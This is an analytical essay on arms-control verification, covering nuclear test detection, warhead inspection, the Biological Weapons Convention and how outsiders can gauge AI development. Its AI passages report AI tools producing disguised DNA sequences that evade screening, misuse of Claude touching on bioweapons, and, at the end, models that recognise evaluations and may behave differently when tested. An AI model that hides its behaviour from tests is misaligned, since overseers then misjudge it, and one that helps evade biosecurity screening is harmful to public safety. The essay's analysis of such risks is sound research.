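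The United States had tested the method in 1966, when it exploded a nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The device's *yield*, or explosive energy, was equivalent to 380 tons of TNT. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been if the device had been packed tightly in the salt. For a yield of 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT), a tester would need a cavity roughly 50 metres across.

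Seismologists got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces strong compression waves. An earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault, which produces relatively more sideways shaking and stronger waves along the surface. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone can drill, which rules out an explosion.

Estimating the size of a test was harder. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists later arrived at a formula close to

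magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, which produces a seismic magnitude of about 6.1 at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American analysts had learned to estimate yields from tests in Nevada, where hotter rock absorbs more of the signal and the same explosion registers about 0.35 lower. Applying the Nevada figures to Kazakhstan would have made a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, largely because of this kind of error.

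In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests from close by. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan in September. Scientists calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed cables near the bomb, and could compare it with the seismic reading. Egel and Vaynman note that the joint work changed what both governments thought their instruments could do. The two governments agreed on stronger verification rules, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

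The Group of Scientific Experts had been preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests since 1976. Its members, from countries on both sides of the Cold War, designed a shared network and ran trials of it in 1984, 1991 and 1995, exchanging data from stations around the world. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could adopt a design the group had already tried out. Daley offers this as a model for AI, but warns that two decades would be too slow.

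### What the test-ban network can detect

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. Of these, 170 detect vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion. About nine-tenths of the 321 stations are operating.

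The network's designers aimed to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere. The treaty's organisation now says the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and smaller ones in many places. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 2012 that the seismic stations had a 90% chance of detecting events of about magnitude 3.8 anywhere and 3.4 across most of the northern continents. By the formula above, those magnitudes correspond to explosions of roughly 140 and 40 tons in hard rock, although the relationship is less certain for such small yields. With perfect decoupling, an explosion of nearly 3 kilotons would produce the same seismic signal as the 40-ton one.

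The network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests:

| Date | Magnitude | Radioactive xenon linked to the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | No |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan 55 days later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | No conclusive detection |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | No conclusive detection |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | No conclusive detection |

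Seismic stations detected North Korea's first test even though it probably had a yield below 1 kiloton and the network was little more than half built. The seismic record is excellent, but the xenon record is much weaker. This matters because seismic stations can identify an explosion but can't tell whether it was nuclear, and a tester could pass off a small nuclear explosion as a conventional one. North Korea also wanted the world to know about its tests, so they show how well the network detects explosions of this size but not how well it would detect one that a country was trying to hide.

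Test detection has also produced false alarms. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test after a small tremor near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed it under the sea, about 130 km from the site, and concluded that it was an earthquake. Even a very accurate network will produce false alarms because earthquakes are common. If analysts examined 10,000 tremors a year and misjudged one in a thousand, they would have ten false alarms a year, probably many more than there are real tests.

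### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. American officials pointed to a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded near China's test site at Lop Nur. China denied the charge. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear test. He said these data alone could not establish the cause.

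By the formula for Kazakhstan, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of explosive packed tightly in hard rock, which might be an ordinary industrial or military blast. If the tester had achieved the full factor of 70, it could have been a nuclear explosion of almost 400 tons. The recording fits both the accusation and innocent explanations, so it gives people little reason to change their minds, whether or not they already suspected China.

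The treaty provides for inspections to settle ambiguous cases like this one. If 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for fresh cavities, disturbed ground and leaking gas. But the treaty has never come into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates without these inspections, so governments are again arguing about faint signals, as they did in 1963, although the signals in dispute are now much smaller.

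### Trials of warhead inspection that hides the design

Missile treaties counted launchers, but they counted warheads only while they were on missiles. A treaty that limited all warheads would need inspectors to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead without learning how it worked. The United States tested this in a 1967 exercise on its own territory, sending real and fake warheads through dismantlement plants. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting fakes, but they also learned more secrets.

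In 1989 American scientists placed a radiation detector above a missile launch tube on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and easily recognised the uranium and plutonium in the warhead. But a detailed radiation spectrum can also help an expert work out the warhead's design. Researchers therefore developed *information barriers*, which enclose the detector and a simple computer in a box. The computer checks, for instance, whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, and the box shows only a green or red light.

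Both the inspectors and the hosts have to trust the box. The inspectors may fear a hidden switch that makes it always show a green light, and the hosts may fear a hidden memory that stores the spectrum. One solution is for the hosts to build several identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another away to examine. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector, with a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead.

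Physicists at Princeton demonstrated a different method in 2016, based on a zero-knowledge proof. The inspectors shine neutrons through an object and count how many reach each detector behind it. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that will bring the total to a fixed number if the object is genuine. If the fixed number is 1,000 and 600 neutrons should reach one detector, the host loads it with 400. Every detector then shows about 1,000 for a genuine object, whatever its design, while a fake leaves some totals too high or too low.

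A dishonest host might load the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on a warhead they already trust. The host can't predict their choice, so a mismatched set has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud each round. After ten rounds, a cheating host would have less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection.

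The experiment used small blocks of metal, not warheads. The method also needs at least one warhead that inspectors know to be real, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. No treaty has yet used either approach to count warheads, so their performance against a state determined to cheat is unknown. Both can authenticate only what the host presents, so neither would detect a warhead hidden in an undeclared bunker.

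### How many violations went unseen

None of these records gives a true detection probability, because that would require knowing how many violations there were. If monitors caught ten violations, they may have found all of them or only a fifth of 50. It is just as hard to establish how many violations states decided against for fear of being caught.

Some misses come to light later because governments disclose them. In 1993 the United States disclosed 204 secret underground tests, only some of which outside seismologists had found. Those tests were legal, and better instruments would catch many of them today. South Korea's experiments became known because its government reported them. But states that open their archives or confess are not typical of those that cheat, and any count of misses leaves out violations that were neither detected nor disclosed.

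Researchers can partly get round this problem by running trials in which the organisers know the answer. In 2014 the test-ban organisation sent about 40 inspectors to search an area of Jordan near the Dead Sea for signs of an imaginary nuclear test. The organisers had planted the evidence, so they could compare it with what the inspectors found. Such trials can measure how well people and instruments perform against a known deception, but they are less informative about a government that has years to prepare its own deception and can turn inspectors away.

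## Why the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but assigns nobody to check that its parties comply. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA). It added to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The convention had 189 parties, according to the Washington Times (2025). A government that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

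### A ban on purposes, not objects

Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes. Analysts call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, it keeps the ban up to date by covering pathogens not yet discovered.

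The same rule makes violations hard to recognise. Any SS-20 missile that inspectors found violated the INF Treaty, but a fermenter full of bacteria may be producing either a weapon or a vaccine. Nuclear inspectors can check a state's capabilities without judging its intentions. Capability checks reveal little in biology, because any country with a modern drug industry has most of the capability to make biological weapons. An inspector has to judge whether a site's size, staffing, records and secrecy fit its owner's stated purpose, which comes close to judging intention.

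Counting material wouldn't help inspectors much either. The IAEA can look for a missing 8 kg of plutonium because plutonium is scarce and slow to make. Microbes multiply, so a state could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow more afterwards. A bomb filled with a biological agent would be good evidence of hostile purpose, but a state can put off making one until it expects to fight.

Governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they thought little was at stake. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and his officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. Britain had proposed UN investigations of suspected violations, but the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory.

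### What the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian drug and vaccine work and employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg.

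In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After émigrés' accounts reached Western newspapers, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. These were signs of a serious accident, but they did not prove its cause.

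Scientists disagreed for more than a decade. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led investigations in the city in 1992 and 1993. Most hospital records were missing or held by the KGB, according to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs, so the investigators traced victims' families and asked where each victim had lived and worked. Russian pathologists had also kept autopsy material. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) describes their finding that the victims had inhaled the spores, which tainted meat could not explain.

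The team's map was the strongest evidence. Its 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, had already blamed the military in 1992, as Russia's president.

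The best estimate is that at least 66 people died. In 1988, Soviet doctors put the toll at 64, and The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported 68 when the joint findings came out. The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* reports that the defector Ken Alibek said he had heard second-hand of about 105 deaths, but no list of names supports that figure.

### What defectors and visitors added

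The map of the outbreak established that one military site had released anthrax, but outsiders needed accounts from people who had worked in the programme to learn its full size and purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992. Defectors can gain from a dramatic story, and experts have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but the two men agreed on the main point, that a civilian organisation had been hiding a large military programme.

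Pasechnik's account led Britain and the United States to press Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts kept them out of some laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At one institute, senior officials contradicted an admission by their technical staff. The visitors saw test chambers and production equipment that made little sense for the civilian work their hosts described. They found no weapons, but they left more suspicious than they had arrived.

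Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open non-military biological sites to one another at any time, with military sites to follow under rules still to be negotiated. American and British teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological sites, so nobody outside the country can confirm that all the work stopped.

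The visits show that trained people can notice a false story, especially if a defector has told them where to look. But a government has to let them in, and Moscow did so when it was weak and wanted Western help.

### Whether fear of an American programme drove the Soviet one

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that toured American sites, saw derelict buildings where he had expected weapons plants, and changed his mind. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and Cold War historian, has argued that the United States may itself have encouraged the Soviet belief by using double agents to pass on false hints of secret weapons work.

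If so, this was a security dilemma in which one side really had disarmed. The gesture also failed Kydd's test for a reassuring signal. American officials thought biological weapons were of little use, so they sacrificed little by giving them up, and the Soviet Union had no way to check that the United States had done so.

Fear explains the leadership's decisions less well. Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s, long before the United States had a programme. Scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov did much to bring about the expansion of the early 1970s by telling the leadership that new genetic methods had military promise, which also won money for their field. No convincing Soviet intelligence report of a hidden American programme has come to light. Belief in one probably did more to help managers recruit staff and justify the work than to cause the Soviet programme, though the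 military archives that could settle the question remain closed.

### What trial inspections found

In 1992 and 1993, government experts studied 21 possible ways of checking compliance with the treaty, from satellite images to sampling inside facilities. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. A United Nations (1994) conference paper records a general view that their report was a good basis for further work, although questions about types and quantities of agents remained open.

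Several governments also held trial inspections. Britain ran some at drug and vaccine sites, and Canada and the Netherlands jointly ran one at a large vaccine plant. The British organisers reported that inspectors could judge whether a site's work fitted its stated purpose if they could read records, question staff and move around. The hosts could protect commercial secrets through managed access.

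These trials are good evidence about the burden on honest companies but weaker evidence about anything else. The sites were innocent and their owners had agreed to take part, so the trials could not measure the chance of catching a cheat. There were also too few trials to measure the false alarm rate well. Even if ten such visits produced no false accusations, the true rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten visits would still produce none about one time in 20.

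In Iraq and Russia, inspectors facing hostile hosts made progress by finding inconsistencies in the accounts they were given. Iraq, for example, had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Records and interviews seem to be more useful than measuring instruments in biology, while the reverse is true for nuclear tests.

### How the verification protocol collapsed

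Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In 1997 governments still disputed the deadline for a first declaration, the organisation that would receive it, and the word "verification", all of which are in square brackets in the negotiating body's draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). In March 2001 the chairman produced a compromise text. It proposed that parties would declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and plants, a new organisation would make some routine visits, and any party could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

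The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. That December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. American opposition was decisive, but the protocol had other problems and might have failed even with American support. Daley lists disputes over export controls, commercial secrets and biodefence. On export controls, several developing countries wanted fewer limits on trade in biological equipment, while the exporting countries wanted to keep the right to refuse a sale.

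American drug companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets they had spent years developing. Supporters answered that inspectors had visited commercial chemical plants since 1997 under the treaty banning chemical weapons, and that trial inspections had protected secrets. But sampling is riskier at a biological plant than at a chemical one, because a swab may pick up a living production strain that a competitor could grow. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing samples on site and leaving them there, though the results would be somewhat less accurate.

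The trade-off between transparency and security is sharper in biodefence. A laboratory that studies how an attack might work also learns which attacks would succeed, and no government wants to show visitors those findings. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, using harmless microbes, to find out whether such a plant could be detected. The CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive. A foreign inspector who came across either project would have had trouble telling whether it was defensive, and critics argued that concealing this kind of work makes other states suspect a weapons programme. Both sides had a point, and a general declaration that such projects existed might have addressed most of the critics' concern without revealing the findings.

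The American government also feared that clean inspections would create false confidence. If inspections exposed only one secret programme in ten, a government that thought there was a 10% chance that a rival had one should still put the chance at about 9% after a clean inspection. If it wrongly believed that inspections caught 90% of programmes, it would lower its estimate to about 1% and might neglect its defences.

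This is a good reason not to overrate inspections, but a weaker reason not to have them. Supporters replied that even weak inspections force a cheating state to keep false records and train staff to repeat them, and that each declaration is a claim a defector or spy could contradict. The alternative since 2001 has been annual declarations that about half of the parties submit and nobody checks, which give even less reason for confidence than weak inspections would.

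Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that some experts now think true verification may be impossible because of dual use, a problem Vaynman and Volpe also identify in their classification. This is probably right if verification means near certainty that no programme exists. Governments have accepted much less certainty in other treaties, but usually where a small violation would have mattered less.

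### The American proposal for verification with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

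No plan followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), an account by a long-time observer of the treaty's meetings, found no fact sheet, background document or working paper from the American government. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, told a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help states to fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and trace their source. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The officials who spoke alongside him sidestepped a question about how to test an AI system's reliability for this purpose.

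The tasks DiNanno listed are sensible uses of AI. Software that reads scientific papers, job advertisements and trade records might detect that an institute has stopped publishing while buying more equipment. But a secret vaccine project could leave the same traces as a weapons project, so this pattern would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of guilt. Rivals would also have to trust the software and its data. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be here, but that none expects it to fill the gap by itself. He thinks the speech matters more as a political opening.

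### The talks in 2026

The treaty's parties set up a working group at their 2022 review conference, and it has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty since then. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification. Every decision needs consensus, so one government can block the result.

In February 2026, CBW Events reported clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a further group on compliance and verification. The parties disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on the bans on acquiring and keeping weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more, and some of them wanted to include the treaty's promise to share biology for peaceful uses. Delegates also argued over whether every verification measure must be legally binding, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding" itself. That month,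 according to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise in which the future group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, by the end of August. Agreement is further off than this figure suggests, because the remainder includes some of the hardest disputes, such as the role of consensus in the new bodies, and delegates had refused to confirm some wording that they had accepted informally. None of the text is binding until delegates adopt the whole report. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections. Iran also submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful biological facilities, a natural concern given that its declared nuclear plants have been bombed.

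The group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode without an agreement. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, but that treaty bans only use, so using it would mean investigating attacks and giving up on finding weapons programmes. Even an agreement in December would not bring inspectors soon, because it would lead to more talks about verification.

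### Accusations that nobody can settle

The US State Department has judged since 2021, in its annual compliance reports, that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It has also raised concerns about China and Iran. All four deny wrongdoing. The public versions of these reports contain little of the evidence, so outsiders can't assess how strong it is.

Russia has also made accusations, saying in 2022 that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories studied and monitored diseases for public health. Russia used both of the treaty's procedures. It first called a formal consultation, which ended without agreement, and then asked the Security Council for an investigation. When the Council voted on the request that November, only Russia and China supported it. The United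 States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The evidence Russia presented was weak, and Fluegel describes its campaign as disinformation. The episode also shows how the lack of inspectors hurts an honest state, since the United States and Ukraine had no trusted body that could visit the laboratories and clear them. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the Russian charges among the events that led the parties to discuss verification again.

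### Which measures detect a programme and which only its effects

Other arrangements do part of the work that inspectors might have done, though most of them watch for something other than a state programme:

| Arrangement | What it can detect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and defectors | A secret programme and its purpose | Before use, sometimes years late |
| Annual declarations | Gaps in a state's account of its work | Before use, if someone checks them |
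| DNA synthesis screening | A suspicious order | Before use, if the buyer needs an outside supplier |
| Wastewater and genetic surveillance | A disease that is already spreading | After release |
| Attribution | Where an outbreak came from | After release, often years later |

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many do so voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. The lists also need updating. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI tools could produce disguised sequences that some screening software missed. Before publishing, they had worked with suppliers to improve the software, an approach similar to the confidential warnings in Ding's model. Screening works best against individuals and small groups, since a government can make its own DNA or order it through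 a respectable institute.

Surveillance can detect the disease itself. Public health agencies test sewage and travellers for known pathogens, and some projects read all the genetic material in a sample to detect unfamiliar ones. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected gives about ten days' more warning than one that needs one in 100. Surveillance can't reveal a weapon in storage, and it can't easily distinguish an attack from a natural outbreak. False alarms are also a problem. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities, produced about 150 detections between 2003 and 2014, none of which came from an attack.

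Attribution combines genetic comparison, interviews and intelligence to find the source of an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified may hold back. Attribution has usually been slow. Explaining the Sverdlovsk outbreak took about 15 years. Scientists were still adding to the explanation in 2016, when they reconstructed the strain's genome from autopsy specimens (Medical Xpress, *Study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome from autopsy specimens*, 2016). After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory. The US National Academies later found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, partly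 because China has not released all the early data.

The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack if the country concerned lets them in. This power covers only the alleged use of biological weapons, so it would not apply to a programme like the Soviet one unless a biological agent escaped.

One advantage of these measures over inspections is that a country can test its cities' sewage without showing a rival its military laboratories. The measures may also make an attack less attractive by limiting the harm it would do. But a government learns little from them about what its rival is planning.

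### Small groups and AI

The convention requires each government to ban biological weapons within its territory, but a government can pass the law, declare its laboratories and admit every inspector without knowing what a few people are doing in a rented room. Small groups have no declared sites to inspect and may buy too little equipment for anyone to notice. Threats of sanctions or retaliation against a state don't deter such groups. Better verification between states would therefore do little to stop them from making biological weapons.

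AI could increase it by giving people advice that used to require years of training or expert colleagues. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic documented, for the first time, incidents of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported one user who had tried to create a guide to making them. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, by a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how Anthropic tried to judge users' intentions. The company combined technical signs, such as the kind of pathogen involved, with context, such as the user's institution and any attempt to hide an identity or location. Even so, its AI model Claude answered one user's questions because the research also had a legitimate purpose. A company reading its users' requests faces the same dual-use problem as an inspector in a vaccine plant.

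Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that AI changes much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI helps people design them but not deploy them. He understates how often people have used them, since Japan spread disease in China during the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters were also an attack. Their unpredictability gives most governments a good reason to hold back, but it might not restrain a group that doesn't care whom it infects.

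Controls on small groups are most useful where the groups need outside help, such as from a DNA supplier or an AI company. These companies can refuse or report a request, but an AI company cannot monitor people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Governments could agree on common rules for these companies, so that a buyer refused in one country could not order from another. Compliance with these rules would be easier to check than compliance with the convention, because an auditor could send test orders to a DNA supplier and count how many it stopped.

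## What outsiders can observe of AI development

Developing the most capable AI models is harder to hide than running a secret germ laboratory, because it takes buildings full of expensive chips that together use as much electricity as a city. Companies also sell access to their models, so a rival government can test them like any other customer. Outsiders therefore have a rough idea of how much computing power the leading developers own and what their released models can do. They know much less about unreleased models, the speed of research and what China's leaders want from AI.

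### Counting chips, data centres and power

Estimates of computing power usually start with sales. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter, and analysts divide it by estimated prices to estimate how many chips it sold. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had sold computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. The world total is the most reliable figure, because few companies make these chips and most of them must report to shareholders.

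It is harder to work out where the chips went. American rules have barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but some buyers smuggle them in. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Estimates of China's own chip production also differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported production plans that implied about 300,000 of a single Huawei model. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a count of the chips inside China would miss. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi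 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Data centres are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by counting the cooling units on and around its buildings, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that must be removed. It also uses building permits and company announcements. If it can't identify the cooling equipment, its estimate can be off by a factor of two in either direction. In late 2025 its public database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power, mostly at large American sites.

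The errors grow when an analyst tries to infer a training run from a building. Suppose that the cooling equipment suggests 150 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and in practice performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 75 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW |
| Chips on site | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
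| Share of chips used for the run | Half | All | All |
| Length of the run | 50 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Operations | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is 16 times the low one. An outsider could say with some confidence that the site had not performed 10²⁷ operations in those 100 days, but could not tell whether it had trained a large model, answered customers' questions or been half idle. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini model in 2023.

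Physical evidence is better for predicting what a developer could do later. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so rivals can see the construction of much of the computing power that a developer will have next year.

### How far Chinese models are behind

Outsiders can test released models directly. Many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run and examine them in private. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. Early in 2026 it calculated that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. As of late 2026, the best openly available models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the leading American models.

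A single release can substantially change an estimate of China's lag in AI. The top score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at that rate. An analyst would have estimated China's lag as about four months longer just after the release than just before it, although nothing had changed in China.

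Test scores can also make a developer look more independent than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for training. A company that learns from a rival's answers may gain real capability and come close to the rival's score without being able to make the next advance by itself.

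Progress also depends on access to chips. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer use Nvidia chips abroad. If that is right, the gap could widen in 2027. Public benchmarks would show this only after the delay, and they would not detect a secret government project at all.

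### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies use new models internally before they sell them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved enough International Mathematical Olympiad problems for a gold medal, and said it would not release a model that capable in mathematics for several months. In December 2026 Anthropic published an internal model's solution to a decades-old mathematics problem.

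These cases suggest that outsiders see a company's best work a few months late. The delay may be shorter now that companies release models more often, but a company can still hold back a particular model. The cases are a poor sample, because companies choose which internal successes to announce.

When AI progress is faster, the same delay in releasing a model hides a larger gap in capability from outsiders. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length was measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model seven months ahead of the public ones could handle tasks almost four times as long.

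Hidden models also affect the comparison between countries. If American companies hold their models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, a seven-month American lead in released models means an 11-month lead in internal models. If the delays are reversed, the lead in internal models is three months.

Transparency laws give governments somewhat more information than they give the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report on how they assessed that model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.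 The public has no right to see these summaries, and companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish.

The California law also requires a developer to tell the emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. In China, companies must register generative AI services that they offer to the public, but not models that only their own staff use.

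A rival would learn little from this about a developer's progress since its last release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to keep to a slower pace if each quickly sees the other's internal progress, but none of these laws requires that.

### Why developers are unsure of their own progress

Even someone with full access to a laboratory might misjudge its progress. METR's November report found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. To test whether a model can do a week's work, an evaluator has to design a task of that length and usually pay skilled people to attempt it. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model had completed nearly every task METR had. METR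 has since made harder tasks, which give estimates of up to 27 hours for public models. Unlike much of research, those tasks have answers that an evaluator can check.

Some models also show signs of recognising tests. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the company found more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. These signs do not show that the model hid any ability. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its developer may misjudge how it will behave in ordinary use, and an outside inspector who runs the same tests will make the same mistake.

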